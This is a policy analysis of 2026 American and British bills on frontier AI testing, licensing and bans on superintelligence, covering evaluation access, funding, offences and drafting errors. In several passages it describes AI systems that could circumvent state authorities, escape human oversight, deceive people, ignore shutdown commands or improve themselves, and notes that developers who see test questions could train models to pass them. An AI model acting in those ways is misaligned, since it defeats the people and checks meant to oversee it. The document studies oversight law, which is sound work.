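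The bill could give officials access to a model before its release. A covered developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the department could argue that it may demand code and partly trained weights from the first day and fine a company that refuses. The company could reply that a system is covered only once its training has used more than 10^26 operations. Even if the department won, it could not halt the run, though it could inspect the model and recommend ways to contain it. If a thief copied the weights during training, the developer might not have broken any rule in the bill.

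### Tests, a plan for Congress and nationalisation

The Secretary would have 90 days from enactment to set up the programme. The Department of Energy is a sensible home for it because the department's nuclear weapons laboratories already have supercomputers and staff cleared to handle secrets. The programme would offer classified tests, including attempts to get round a model's safeguards with methods at least as strong as those expected from real attackers. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent outside assessments.

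Some of the risks the programme must look for are hard to test. The bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, which, read literally, covers a chatbot that writes 120 words when the user asked for 100. Adverse incidents include a significant erosion of civil liberties or of healthy labour markets, which nobody can measure by examining one model in a laboratory.

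The Secretary must send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment and update it every year. If the programme opened on day 90, its staff would have 270 days to test models and write the plan. The plan must recommend standards and licensing requirements and outline automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. The bill does not restrict training, but it could therefore lead to a licensing requirement for training if the test results supported one and Congress agreed.

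The programme must also prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seems likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". This only requires officials to study nationalization, and the government would need other legal authority to take over a company.

The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it, but the bill carelessly does not expressly end the duty to take part in it. Read literally, the bill would then bar companies from releasing large models, because they could not take part in a closed programme. The same problem could arise at the start, when the duties would apply before the programme opened. A court would probably avoid both results, but Congress could prevent them by adding a sentence to the bill.

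### What an evaluation body needs

A tester with an ordinary user's access can test a model only with its safeguards on, and only for as long as the developer allows. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, reports that developers often give the American government versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions shows what the model could do for someone who had defeated the safeguards. Testers who have the weights can also retrain the model to bring out abilities that ordinary questions miss, and can run tests without the developer seeing the questions. Access to the training data helps them check whether a high score reflects real ability or answers that were already in that data.

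Testing agents also requires a record of every step. In the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only the booking can miss a huge mistake the agent made along the way.

All this takes hardware, though far less than training does. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion parameters fills 800 gigabytes. An H100 holds 80, so the testers need more than ten chips just to load it. Suppose they then run 10,000 agent tasks of a million tokens each:

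10^10 tokens × 2 × (4 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^21 FLOP

A hundred H100s running at 10% of their peak speed would finish in about nine days. The testers would have to repeat some of this work whenever the developer changed the model or its safeguards.

Some staff also need security clearances, because checking a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon requires knowing the right answer, which is a state secret. Developers have secrets to protect from the testers too, but S. 2938 has no confidentiality clause, so companies would have to rely on the general federal rules against disclosing trade secrets. Even a careful agency would create a new target by gathering sensitive model details in federal systems, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns. An agency holding the weights of every frontier model would be more attractive to a foreign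 spy than any single company. Testing on the developer's own machines would reduce that risk, but the developer could then watch the tests.

Skilled staff may be the hardest of these to get, because the agency has to compete for them with the companies it examines. The Great American AI Act would allow pay above the normal federal scale for critical technical experts, according to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

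### Appropriations, fees and levies

S. 2938 provides no money for the programme. Fines would not fund it, because they normally go to the Treasury and because there would be none if everyone complied.

The usual source of funding is an appropriation, money that Congress votes for an agency, normally each year. It keeps the testers financially independent of the companies, but a later Congress can cut it. A law that only authorises spending provides no money until Congress appropriates it. The Trahan draft authorises $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. In June 2026, a House committee advanced a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte that would write the existing American testing centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

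Fees tie an agency's income to the work it does. Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review new medicines since the 1990s, and the agency has used the money to hire reviewers. The Trahan draft would supplement an appropriation with fees from large frontier developers and private verifiers. But very few frontier AI companies could pay such fees. If five developers each paid $20 million towards a $100 million budget, an agency that drove one of them away would lose a fifth of its income.

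A levy is a compulsory charge on a group of companies, whether or not the agency tests their models that year. A levy of 0.1% on developers with combined revenue of $100 billion would raise the same $100 million. A company could not reduce its bill by submitting fewer models, so a levy suits a permanent testing body better than fees do. The body would still need an appropriation at the start to hire people and buy computers before the first payment arrives.

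Money also affects private evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims rest entirely on tests by AI companies or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

### The British and American institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the science ministry. No statute gives it a right to test models, so it depends on agreements with developers. Alex Sobel's bill would create powers of inspection in Britain. The institute's American counterpart has a budget of $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget, according to the Associated Press. If a technical expert costs $400,000 a year in pay and overheads, the American budget would cover 25 people and leave nothing for computing.

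The American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), within NIST. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It too relies on voluntary agreements. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* describes three new ones, which followed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from August 2024. The centre has since renegotiated those two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements allow tests before and after release, and classified tests. The Congressional Research Service points out that the original Anthropic and OpenAI agreements did not provide for public transparency about the results.

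The centre's position also seems insecure. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House. In November two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that staff had been asked to report there informally. Some critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings, while others think the change might bring the centre more money and influence. S. 2938 would give a testing programme a firmer legal basis, but the president would still appoint the Secretary in charge of it.

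### Sharing models under the June 2026 order

Since June 2026 the United States has also had a voluntary system for sharing models with the government before release. President Trump created it with an executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and defence, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help design a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, but they could offer one day or none.

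Officials finished the detailed framework by early August but kept its contents secret, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unreleased. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose who took part. Altman did say that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive".

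Cooperation may not be fully voluntary in practice, since the export controls on Anthropic's models came only ten days after Trump signed the order. That timing gives developers a good reason to cooperate, but the public cannot check what they agree to.

### Embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working inside a company could see models during training and internal use, which S. 2938 largely does not cover, so the pledges could achieve more than the bill on this point.

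But they are only promises. The Associated Press notes that companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations. An evaluator who finds something alarming may therefore have to choose between staying quiet and losing access. Later that month six technology companies signed a White House accord that calls for an external auditor or evaluator to check their internal controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It covers training as well as deployment but creates no legal duty. (Private auditors with duties under statute are a separate matter.)

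### S. 5061 and the American AI Security Act

Two later bills would make access compulsory. The *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (S. 5061), which U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced on 21 July 2026, would require developers to give the NSA their models, including the weights and the software needed to run them, at least 21 days before release. The bill covers models that perform well, or could be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. It has no compute threshold. A new board would develop the tests for this performance, and the government would sponsor its members for Top Secret clearances.

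The bill does not let the NSA block a release. The agency would offer security guidance, which the developer could ignore, and King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) notes that release would not have to wait for the tests to finish. The minimum fine is $100,000 a day, so fines for 60 days would total at least $6 million, a tenth of the figure under S. 2938. The Attorney General must give an offender notice and seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over. A company could apparently release a model without sharing it, wait for the notice, and then comply without paying anything. Developers would also have to enter models in a public register, but the fine applies only to the duty to give access. Like S. 2938, the bill does not restrict training or internal use.

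The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, comes much closer to requiring approval before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a 30-day NSA review, which officials could extend by another 30 days. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. An agency without enough staff and money to finish on time would therefore let models through unexamined. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and clearances to replace the government, but CAISI's $10 million budget puts the capacity of the government's own testers in question too.

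Both bills and S. 2938 will lapse in January 2027 unless they pass first. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it was unclear what form the party's AI legislation would take.

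## Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would make building superintelligence a crime in Britain, with a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The American testing bills, by contrast, let companies build what they like as long as officials can examine it. The British bill would also restrict work on the abilities that might lead to superintelligence, and these restrictions would affect companies before the ban did. The bill is still a proposal, and the government opposes it.

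The parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg helped ControlAI write the bill, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. ControlAI published the text on 7 September 2026 (MLex, *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group*, 2026). Alex Sobel introduced the bill the next day under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbench MP a few minutes to argue for a new law.

An MP can introduce a bill this way with little more than a title and have the text printed later, so the section numbers and wording below come from ControlAI's May 2026 draft, *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. The known differences from the draft are tiny. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, gives the title without the word "Security". Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes a definition with "capability" where the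 draft has "capabilities".

### A definition based on defeating the state

Under section 3, an AI system is superintelligent if it "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" because it can neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the "relevant human authorities". These are the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services and the police.

The definition contains no compute threshold and no comparison with human experts. A system that proved theorems better than any mathematician would be lawful if it could not defeat the institutions that would normally stop it. A system can meet the definition before it has done any damage. That makes sense, because if the law applied only after a system had defeated the police, they would be unable to arrest its makers.

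The word "circumvent" is much weaker than "neutralise", so a narrow hacking system that slipped past the intelligence services and shut down the power grid might qualify as superintelligence, though few people would call it that. The draft is also unclear about whether a system must be able to defeat all four authorities or only one. One is probably enough, since the list seems to identify which bodies count.

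Sobel and ControlAI used a different definition in a related proposal, an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let a minister shut down data centres in an emergency. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a superintelligent system there is one that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability. It would have to be able to do all three. Two definitions from the same campaign suggest that its own drafters have not settled what they want to ban. (Applying the bill's definition to a particular developer raises further problems of proof.)

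### Compute, skills and accelerants

Building a system to find out whether it meets this definition would be unsafe, so much of the bill deals with what it calls precursors.

A precursor resource is a measurable input that is essential to a process leading towards superintelligence. The minister must list compute as one and may add others, perhaps training data. The bill defines compute as the capacity of chips made mainly for AI, so the term covers hardware rather than the total FLOP of a training run. The bill sets no figure for either.

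A precursor skill is an ability that suggests a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The minister must list four:

- Hacking, meaning gaining unauthorised access to computer systems.
- Manipulation, meaning persuading or deceiving people into doing things that a reasonable person would expect to cause serious harm, or that are materially contrary to public safety or national security. Speech that the European Convention on Human Rights protects does not count as such an action.
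- Acquiring money, credit or income on a scale that would pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- Designing, making, altering or obtaining high-risk technology. This includes chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but also vehicles and robots that can injure people.

The system must be able to do these things "independently", but under the bill's definition it still counts as independent if a person merely types in the commands it dictates or gives it a bank account to use. The skills are also broader than their names suggest. For example, an AI agent that ran a small online shop and used the profits to rent a server would arguably have the third skill.

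A precursor accelerant is a research goal that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The minister must list automated AI research as one, including choosing hypotheses, training models, generating data and designing AI chips. Research counts as automated only if the AI acts with "material autonomy", which means that it decides or materially influences the aims or methods of the work, and no person has specified or approved them before each important stage.

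The bill disregards nominal human involvement for the skills but has no such rule for accelerants, so a company might stay within the law by having an engineer approve every stage in a few seconds. A court could insist that approval requires some thought, but the draft ought to say so, because rubber-stamping is likely once the AI does most of the work.

None of these categories has legal effect until the Home Secretary makes regulations, and the draft sets no deadline for doing so. A reluctant Home Secretary could leave the offences that depend on precursors inactive for a long time. The Home Secretary is responsible for policing and domestic security, while the AI Security Institute belongs to the science ministry. Adding further skills or accelerants would need the approval of both houses of Parliament.

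### The offences

| Offence | State of mind | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or facilitating its development | Intention or reckless disregard | Life in prison; for a company, the greater of £18 million and 10% of worldwide turnover |
| Deploying or operating superintelligence | Intention | The same |
| Pursuing an accelerant | Intention | The same |
| Failing to take prescribed precautions | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine at a level the minister sets |
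| Giving false information, or hiding or destroying records | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison, a fine or both |
| Obstructing an inspector, or disobeying a notice or direction | Intention for obstruction; lack of a reasonable excuse for disobedience | Two years in prison, a fine or both |

The word "facilitating" in the first row extends the offence to companies with no interest in superintelligence. Suppose a company sets out to make a model better at breaking into computers so that it can sell security tests to banks. Section 7(2) treats any activity designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as designed to facilitate superintelligence. Because the company acted intentionally, it has committed the most serious offence in the bill. Under section 7(3), it cannot defend itself by citing its good purposes, its compliance with a voluntary safety code, or the fact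 that the work was a side project of other research.

These rules bind the Crown, and the draft has no exception for defence or intelligence work. Under its wording, a government agency that trained an AI to hack Britain's enemies would be facilitating superintelligence.

A company can be guilty through recklessness even if it never aimed at the skill. Suppose it trains a general coding model that is much better at hacking than the last one. Under section 8(2), a substantial risk of developing or facilitating superintelligence "is presumed to exist" once the company's activities have led to a material improvement in one precursor skill, or are materially connected with one. The prosecution therefore does not have to prove that the model was close to superintelligence. It must still show that the company failed to consider the risk properly, or went ahead when a reasonable person with the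 same knowledge, expertise and resources would not have. If the company also skipped a prescribed precaution connected with that risk, section 8(3) makes the failure sufficient proof of recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

The presumption looks too strong, because it depends on how much a skill improves and ignores the level it reaches. A model that goes from hopeless at hacking to mediocre has improved materially, but that is little evidence of a substantial risk that it will lead to a system capable of defeating the army. The draft's emergency powers depend on the level of a skill, and the presumption could too. Section 8(2) also does not specify whether a defendant can rebut the presumption, though a court would probably allow that. The draft defines a "material" improvement as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but this definition applies only to section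 13, so it does not formally cover the two sections on which a life sentence could depend.

Since 2003, English criminal law has generally treated people as reckless only if they were aware of the risk. The bill also covers people who never gave the risk due consideration. The court must take extra precautions into account, but only those meant to prevent superintelligence, not those that would help contain it once it exists, such as a secure building or a reliable off switch.

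Section 22 also treats individuals as having committed an offence if they are partly responsible for it or take part in activities that contribute to it. To avoid liability, a defendant must show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, had no reasonable way of knowing about them, and took all reasonable steps to avoid them. This defence would probably protect a technician who replaced broken chips, but it would not protect a junior researcher who knew that the team was improving a model's hacking skills. The judge would have to consider the researcher's role and seniority in sentencing.

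### A worked fine, and the destruction of models

Take a developer with worldwide turnover of £20 billion in the year before the offence. The maximum fine is

10% × £20 billion = £2 billion

If the offence continues, the court may add a daily fine of up to 5% of average daily turnover:

5% × (£20 billion ÷ 365) ≈ £2.74 million a day

Sixty days would add about £164 million, for a total of roughly £2.16 billion. The European Union's 3% limit would cap the same company's fine at £600 million. The fixed sum of £18 million is more than 10% of turnover for any company with turnover below £180 million, so a start-up with turnover of £50 million could lose 36% of it. Parliament used the same £18 million and 10% figures in the Online Safety Act 2023.

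The percentage applies to the turnover of the "person" convicted, and the draft has no rule for corporate groups. For example, a British research subsidiary might have turnover of £100 million and its American parent £20 billion. Convicting only the subsidiary would bring a maximum of £18 million plus daily fines. For a fine of £2 billion, prosecutors would have to convict the parent too. That might be possible, because the bill also covers a company that directs or materially influences work in Britain.

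After a conviction for developing, deploying or operating superintelligence, the court must order forfeiture of everything relevant to the offence, including weights, training data, code, research records, hardware and all copies. It must then order their destruction unless they are needed for evidence or investigation. Destroying weights is reasonable if the model is dangerous, but destroying chips makes less sense because they are useful for ordinary work. The chips also often belong to a cloud company that did nothing wrong, and the draft gives that company no right to be heard.

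### Customer registers and prescribed precautions

The Home Secretary could designate any company that supplies or controls AI compute as a regulated provider, starting with those that have a significant share of the national supply. A designated provider would have to keep a register of its customers, recording how much compute each one uses and, as far as the provider knows, for what purpose. It would also have to report regularly to the government on its total capacity and on every customer whose share exceeds a set proportion. Any provider, designated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone is using its chips to commit an offence under the bill. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspected money laundering.

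A threshold based on a customer's share of a provider's chips is a poor way to find large users. If the threshold were 5%, a provider with 100,000 chips would not have to list a customer renting 4,900 of them. A developer that rented 4,900 H100s from each of five such providers would have 24,500. At 40% of peak speed, these could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four months, or longer if splitting the work slowed it down. Officials could find this developer only by requesting the full registers and comparing them. A developer that owns its chips has no customers to register, so its returns would show how much hardware it has but not how it uses it. A limit in FLOP per second, as in ControlAI's earlier compute licence, would catch both developers.

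The minister can add a provider to the list by notice, but removing one requires a vote of both houses. This is probably a mistake, since removing a provider is a trivial decision compared with adding one.

Developers' main duty would be to follow precautions that the minister prescribes. Regulations must require them to filter training data, to avoid rewarding a model for precursor skills, and to manage other abilities that are likely to spill over into those skills. Coding is one such ability, because a model that is good at finding bugs can use them to break into computer systems.

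ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, maintains that a ban would leave other AI alone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he distinguishes superintelligence from AI in general, which he calls vital for defence, science and economic competitiveness. His claim fairly describes what the bill would mean for a hospital that uses AI to read scans, but it is much less accurate for a frontier developer, whose new models usually get better at coding and therefore at hacking.

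The draft sets some limits. Before making the rules, the minister must give Parliament an assessment that sets out the threats, explains how each precaution would reduce them, and gives evidence that the precautions are adequate and go no further than necessary. The minister must review it at least every six months. The burden on a developer must also be proportionate to its risk.

### Tests that the developer may not watch

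In what the bill calls a challenge inspection, inspectors could enter business premises without a warrant, demand documents and explanations, and copy data, which might include model weights. The minister may order an inspection if the company already has duties under the monitoring rules, or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect an offence of development or of pursuing an accelerant.

Inspectors could also require access to any AI system and run their own tests on it. They could forbid the developer to keep the tests' content or detailed results, or to watch or record the tests except where strictly necessary for giving technical help. Otherwise, a developer that sees the questions could train its next model to answer them harmlessly, and the test would then show nothing about the model's real abilities. The American testing bills leave this problem open. But secrecy would be hard to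 enforce on the developer's own servers, where software routinely logs what users type.

It also makes the results hard to challenge. The government may publish only general conclusions, so a company might have to stop work because of a test that it cannot repeat or check. An independent expert with access to the secret results could review them for the company, but the draft does not provide for this.

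The minister could stop work in two ways. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that the company has broken the law or is likely to, and that its activity might contribute to superintelligence. It lasts as long as the minister specifies, with no upper limit. The minister can issue an emergency direction without any breach, given a reasonable belief that a system's precursor skill has reached or is approaching a level that threatens national security, and that the direction is necessary. It lasts up to six months, and the minister must explain any renewal to Parliament. The draft provides no appeal against either order, so a company would have to seek judicial review, in which a court normally examines whether an official acted lawfully and does not decide the technical question afresh.

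The bill would also encourage people to report accidents and breaches. Regulations must ensure that companies that had taken the prescribed measures are not deterred from reporting accidents, and must reduce the liability of those who report others before coming under investigation themselves. Whistleblowers must have secure, anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and immunity if they acted in good faith and tried to prevent the breach. The government would have six months after the bill became law to make these regulations, but the offences would take effect after three. For up to three months, a developer that reported an accident could therefore be giving prosecutors evidence against itself without these protections in place.

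### No licence, no funded evaluator and some drafting errors

The May draft does not require developers to get a licence before starting a training run, whereas ControlAI's 2025 brief based its whole system on licences. This saves paperwork and avoids some of the favouritism that critics of licensing fear. But it also creates uncertainty, because a company must decide for itself whether its run is legal and may learn that it was wrong only when an inspector arrives or a jury convicts. With life imprisonment as the maximum penalty, many developers would probably prefer a licence, or at least a way to get an official answer in advance.

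The draft also creates no evaluation body and provides no money for one. The minister may appoint people to run tests and may delegate enforcement to a public authority, which could be the AI Security Institute, though the draft does not name it. The lack of a funded body may be partly because a bill that requires new public spending needs a Commons resolution that only a minister can move, so a backbencher cannot fund an agency without the government's help. Even so, the inspections and six-monthly assessments would need skilled staff, and the draft could have given a named body the duty to provide them.

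Several of the bill's cross-references are wrong, including two that affect criminal penalties. Section 18 sets the penalty for pursuing an accelerant by referring to section 14(1), but section 14 has no numbered subsections. Section 20 sets the fine for breaking the precautions by referring to section 13(7), which covers the minister's duty to review the assessment. The offence is in section 13(9). Courts can correct obvious slips, but they are more cautious with criminal penalties. Prosecutors could instead charge the pursuit of an accelerant as facilitating superintelligence, because section 7(2) counts it as a form of that activity.

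The bill's other drafting errors are harmless. Sections 6(3) and 6(5) each refer to themselves instead of the preceding subsection, section 25(2) lists a power of the minister among the duties of companies, and section 34(3)(a) cites section 36 for a definition that is in section 35.

Another error affects whistleblowers. The immunity covers prosecution "under this Part", which is Part 4, on enforcement, but the offences of developing superintelligence and pursuing accelerants are in Parts 2 and 3. On that wording, a researcher who blew the whistle would have no guaranteed protection from the charge that carries a life sentence. A committee of MPs could quickly fix all of these errors if the bill ever reached that stage.

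### Reception in Britain

Out-Law News reports that Sobel told the Commons that nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under control, and that it would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". He had broad cross-party support. In July he wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians in backing ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. On 11 September, over 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to seek a treaty when Britain chairs the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. According to Stan, these MPs and peers included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

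The bill would require the Home Secretary to seek a treaty banning superintelligence worldwide, hold a ministerial meeting on it in each half of the year, and prepare and rehearse plans for a superintelligent system appearing anywhere in the world. Supporters need these duties because the bill's offences do not cover work done wholly abroad.

The government opposes a ban, but Figueiredo reported that in September it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Its general policy is to regulate the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, as the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said in a written answer in April (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That policy suits a medical chatbot, which does nothing until somebody uses it, but it does not cover an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face, which began in an internal test, before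 there was a product to regulate.

The government also rejected the idea of a kill switch, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described ministers as struggling to agree on how far the rules should go.

The bill's second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, was due on Friday 13 November. MPs probably did not debate it that day, since Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a later debate as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, was to open that debate on 19 November. Ten Minute Rule bills often go undebated because they come low on the day's list, and once time runs out a single MP can block them by shouting "object".

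That month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a select committee of MPs, proposed a more conventional law. It wants the government to introduce an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and block deployment. The proposal would create the standing regulator that Sobel's bill lacks, but it would not ban superintelligence outright. It also seems more likely to become law, although the government would have to accept it.

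On 30 November, Burnham described the danger in terms closer to the campaigners' own. He told a parliamentary committee that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it could improve itself without human direction, which is the kind of research the bill calls an accelerant. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute, which warned, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

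Burnham's remedies were mostly international. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered developers independent testing by the institute. He asked the companies to be transparent and responsible, but the statement contains no ban and imposes no new legal duty on them.

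## The American Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently ban superintelligence and AI systems that show certain warning signs of it. It would also immediately pause work on other large models, and later let that work resume under a new federal department that decides who may do it. The Act includes a compute threshold and licences, neither of which is in Sobel's bill in Britain.

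Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It was still in committee in November, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The details below come from the sponsors' releases and from press reports on the introduced text, which disagree in places.

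### The data-centre moratorium

Sanders had first tried to slow AI by stopping data centre construction. On 25 March 2026 he introduced S. 4214, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which the U.S. Senate (2026) referred to its commerce committee. The bill would have barred new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez presented the plan with him. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that the aim was to buy time for strong federal rules. The findings in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) include statements by the industry's own leaders, such as Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

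A moratorium on data centre construction takes effect slowly, because developers can keep training on the large clusters they already have. But it can attract support from people who have no opinion about superintelligence and do not want a data centre near their homes. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. The September bill controls training directly, so it depends more on voters and legislators believing that AI could escape human control. If both bills passed, the September bill would arguably be the protective law that ended the moratorium.

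### From "match or exceed" to "exceed"

Under the introduced bill, a system counts as superintelligent if it meets either of two tests, one comparing its thinking with that of humans and the other concerning its power to do catastrophic harm. The sponsors changed both tests in the three weeks between announcing the bill and introducing it. The middle column below follows the summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September, and the last column follows their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted.

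| | Announced | Introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Matches or exceeds that of humans | Exceeds that of humans |
| Breadth | A broad range of domains or tasks | Most domains |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Catastrophic harm | Disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government | Destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government |

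Suppose officials test a model in 100 domains, and it beats people in 30, equals them in 50 and does worse in 20. The announced definition would have banned the model because it matches or exceeds human performance in 80 domains, which is certainly a broad range. But it would not meet the first test in the introduced bill, because it exceeds human performance in only 30.

The change therefore excludes most of what people call artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals human reasoning. OpenAI released its Astra model the day the sponsors announced the bill, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If he was right, the announced definition would probably have made Astra illegal. Under the definition in the bill as introduced, a model like Astra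 would face the pause and the permission system, but OpenAI could eventually get approval for it unless the model also met the catastrophic-harm test. The new wording fits the bill's title better, since few people would call a machine that only equals an office worker superintelligent.

If the bill itself drops the words about easy modification, that would be more worrying, because a developer could build a model just short of superintelligence and leave customers to add the missing capabilities with fine-tuning or software tools. The announced version would have treated that model as superintelligence.

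The second test has also become harder to meet in one respect. A system that spread enough false information to undermine the government without overthrowing it might have met the test as announced, but probably would not meet the current wording. The American test is much harder to meet than the British definition because it requires a threat to humanity or to the survival of the federal government, not just serious damage to national security.

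### Precursor characteristics

Casar also emphasised the bill's ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) gives as examples the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar said the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The British bill treats similar research as an accelerant.

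It is unclear how strict this part would be. Roll Call describes a ban, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a warning sign to watch for. According to the sponsors' release, the new department would supervise the "removal" of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands or carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks, and destruction would be reserved for superintelligence itself. These accounts are compatible if a developer may repair a system with a precursor but may not keep or release it unrepaired. That seems the most sensible reading, because a law that required developers to destroy every model with a precursor would give them a strong reason not to look for one.

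The Act could also affect existing products. A chatbot can deceive people when a user asks it to bluff in poker, and a coding agent can rewrite the settings that control how it works. The American list needs a limit like the one on manipulation in the British bill, or "deceive" could cover nearly every language model on sale. "Uplift" also needs a baseline, since even a chemistry textbook gives a weapon designer some help.

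The precursor ban has an advantage over the other restrictions because it apparently applies at any level of training compute. Sanders's office cites the recent use of AI to create new viruses as one reason for the bill. Biological models as small as AlphaFold would fall far below the pause's compute threshold, so the precursor ban would have to cover any dangerous ones.

### A pause without an end date

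According to Stan, the pause would cover work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The pause would start immediately and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

A run of this size is no longer very expensive. At 40% of its peak speed, one H100 performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so the threshold corresponds to

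10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours

If chips rented for $2 an hour, this would cost about $14 million, far below the $100 million cut-off in California's SB 1047. The pause would therefore apply to well-funded start-ups as well as the largest laboratories. Casar told reporters that it would not stop all AI and was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. That is fair for specialised medical models, but a hospital that wanted a better general-purpose model would also have to wait for the department.

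A new department can open quickly if it takes over existing offices. President Carter signed the law creating the Department of Energy in August 1977, and the department opened eight weeks later with staff from older agencies. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would have far less to take over, since the American testing centre is so small. It would also need a Senate-confirmed secretary, money from Congress, and rules. Federal agencies usually take many months to write rules because they must publish a proposal and consider comments.

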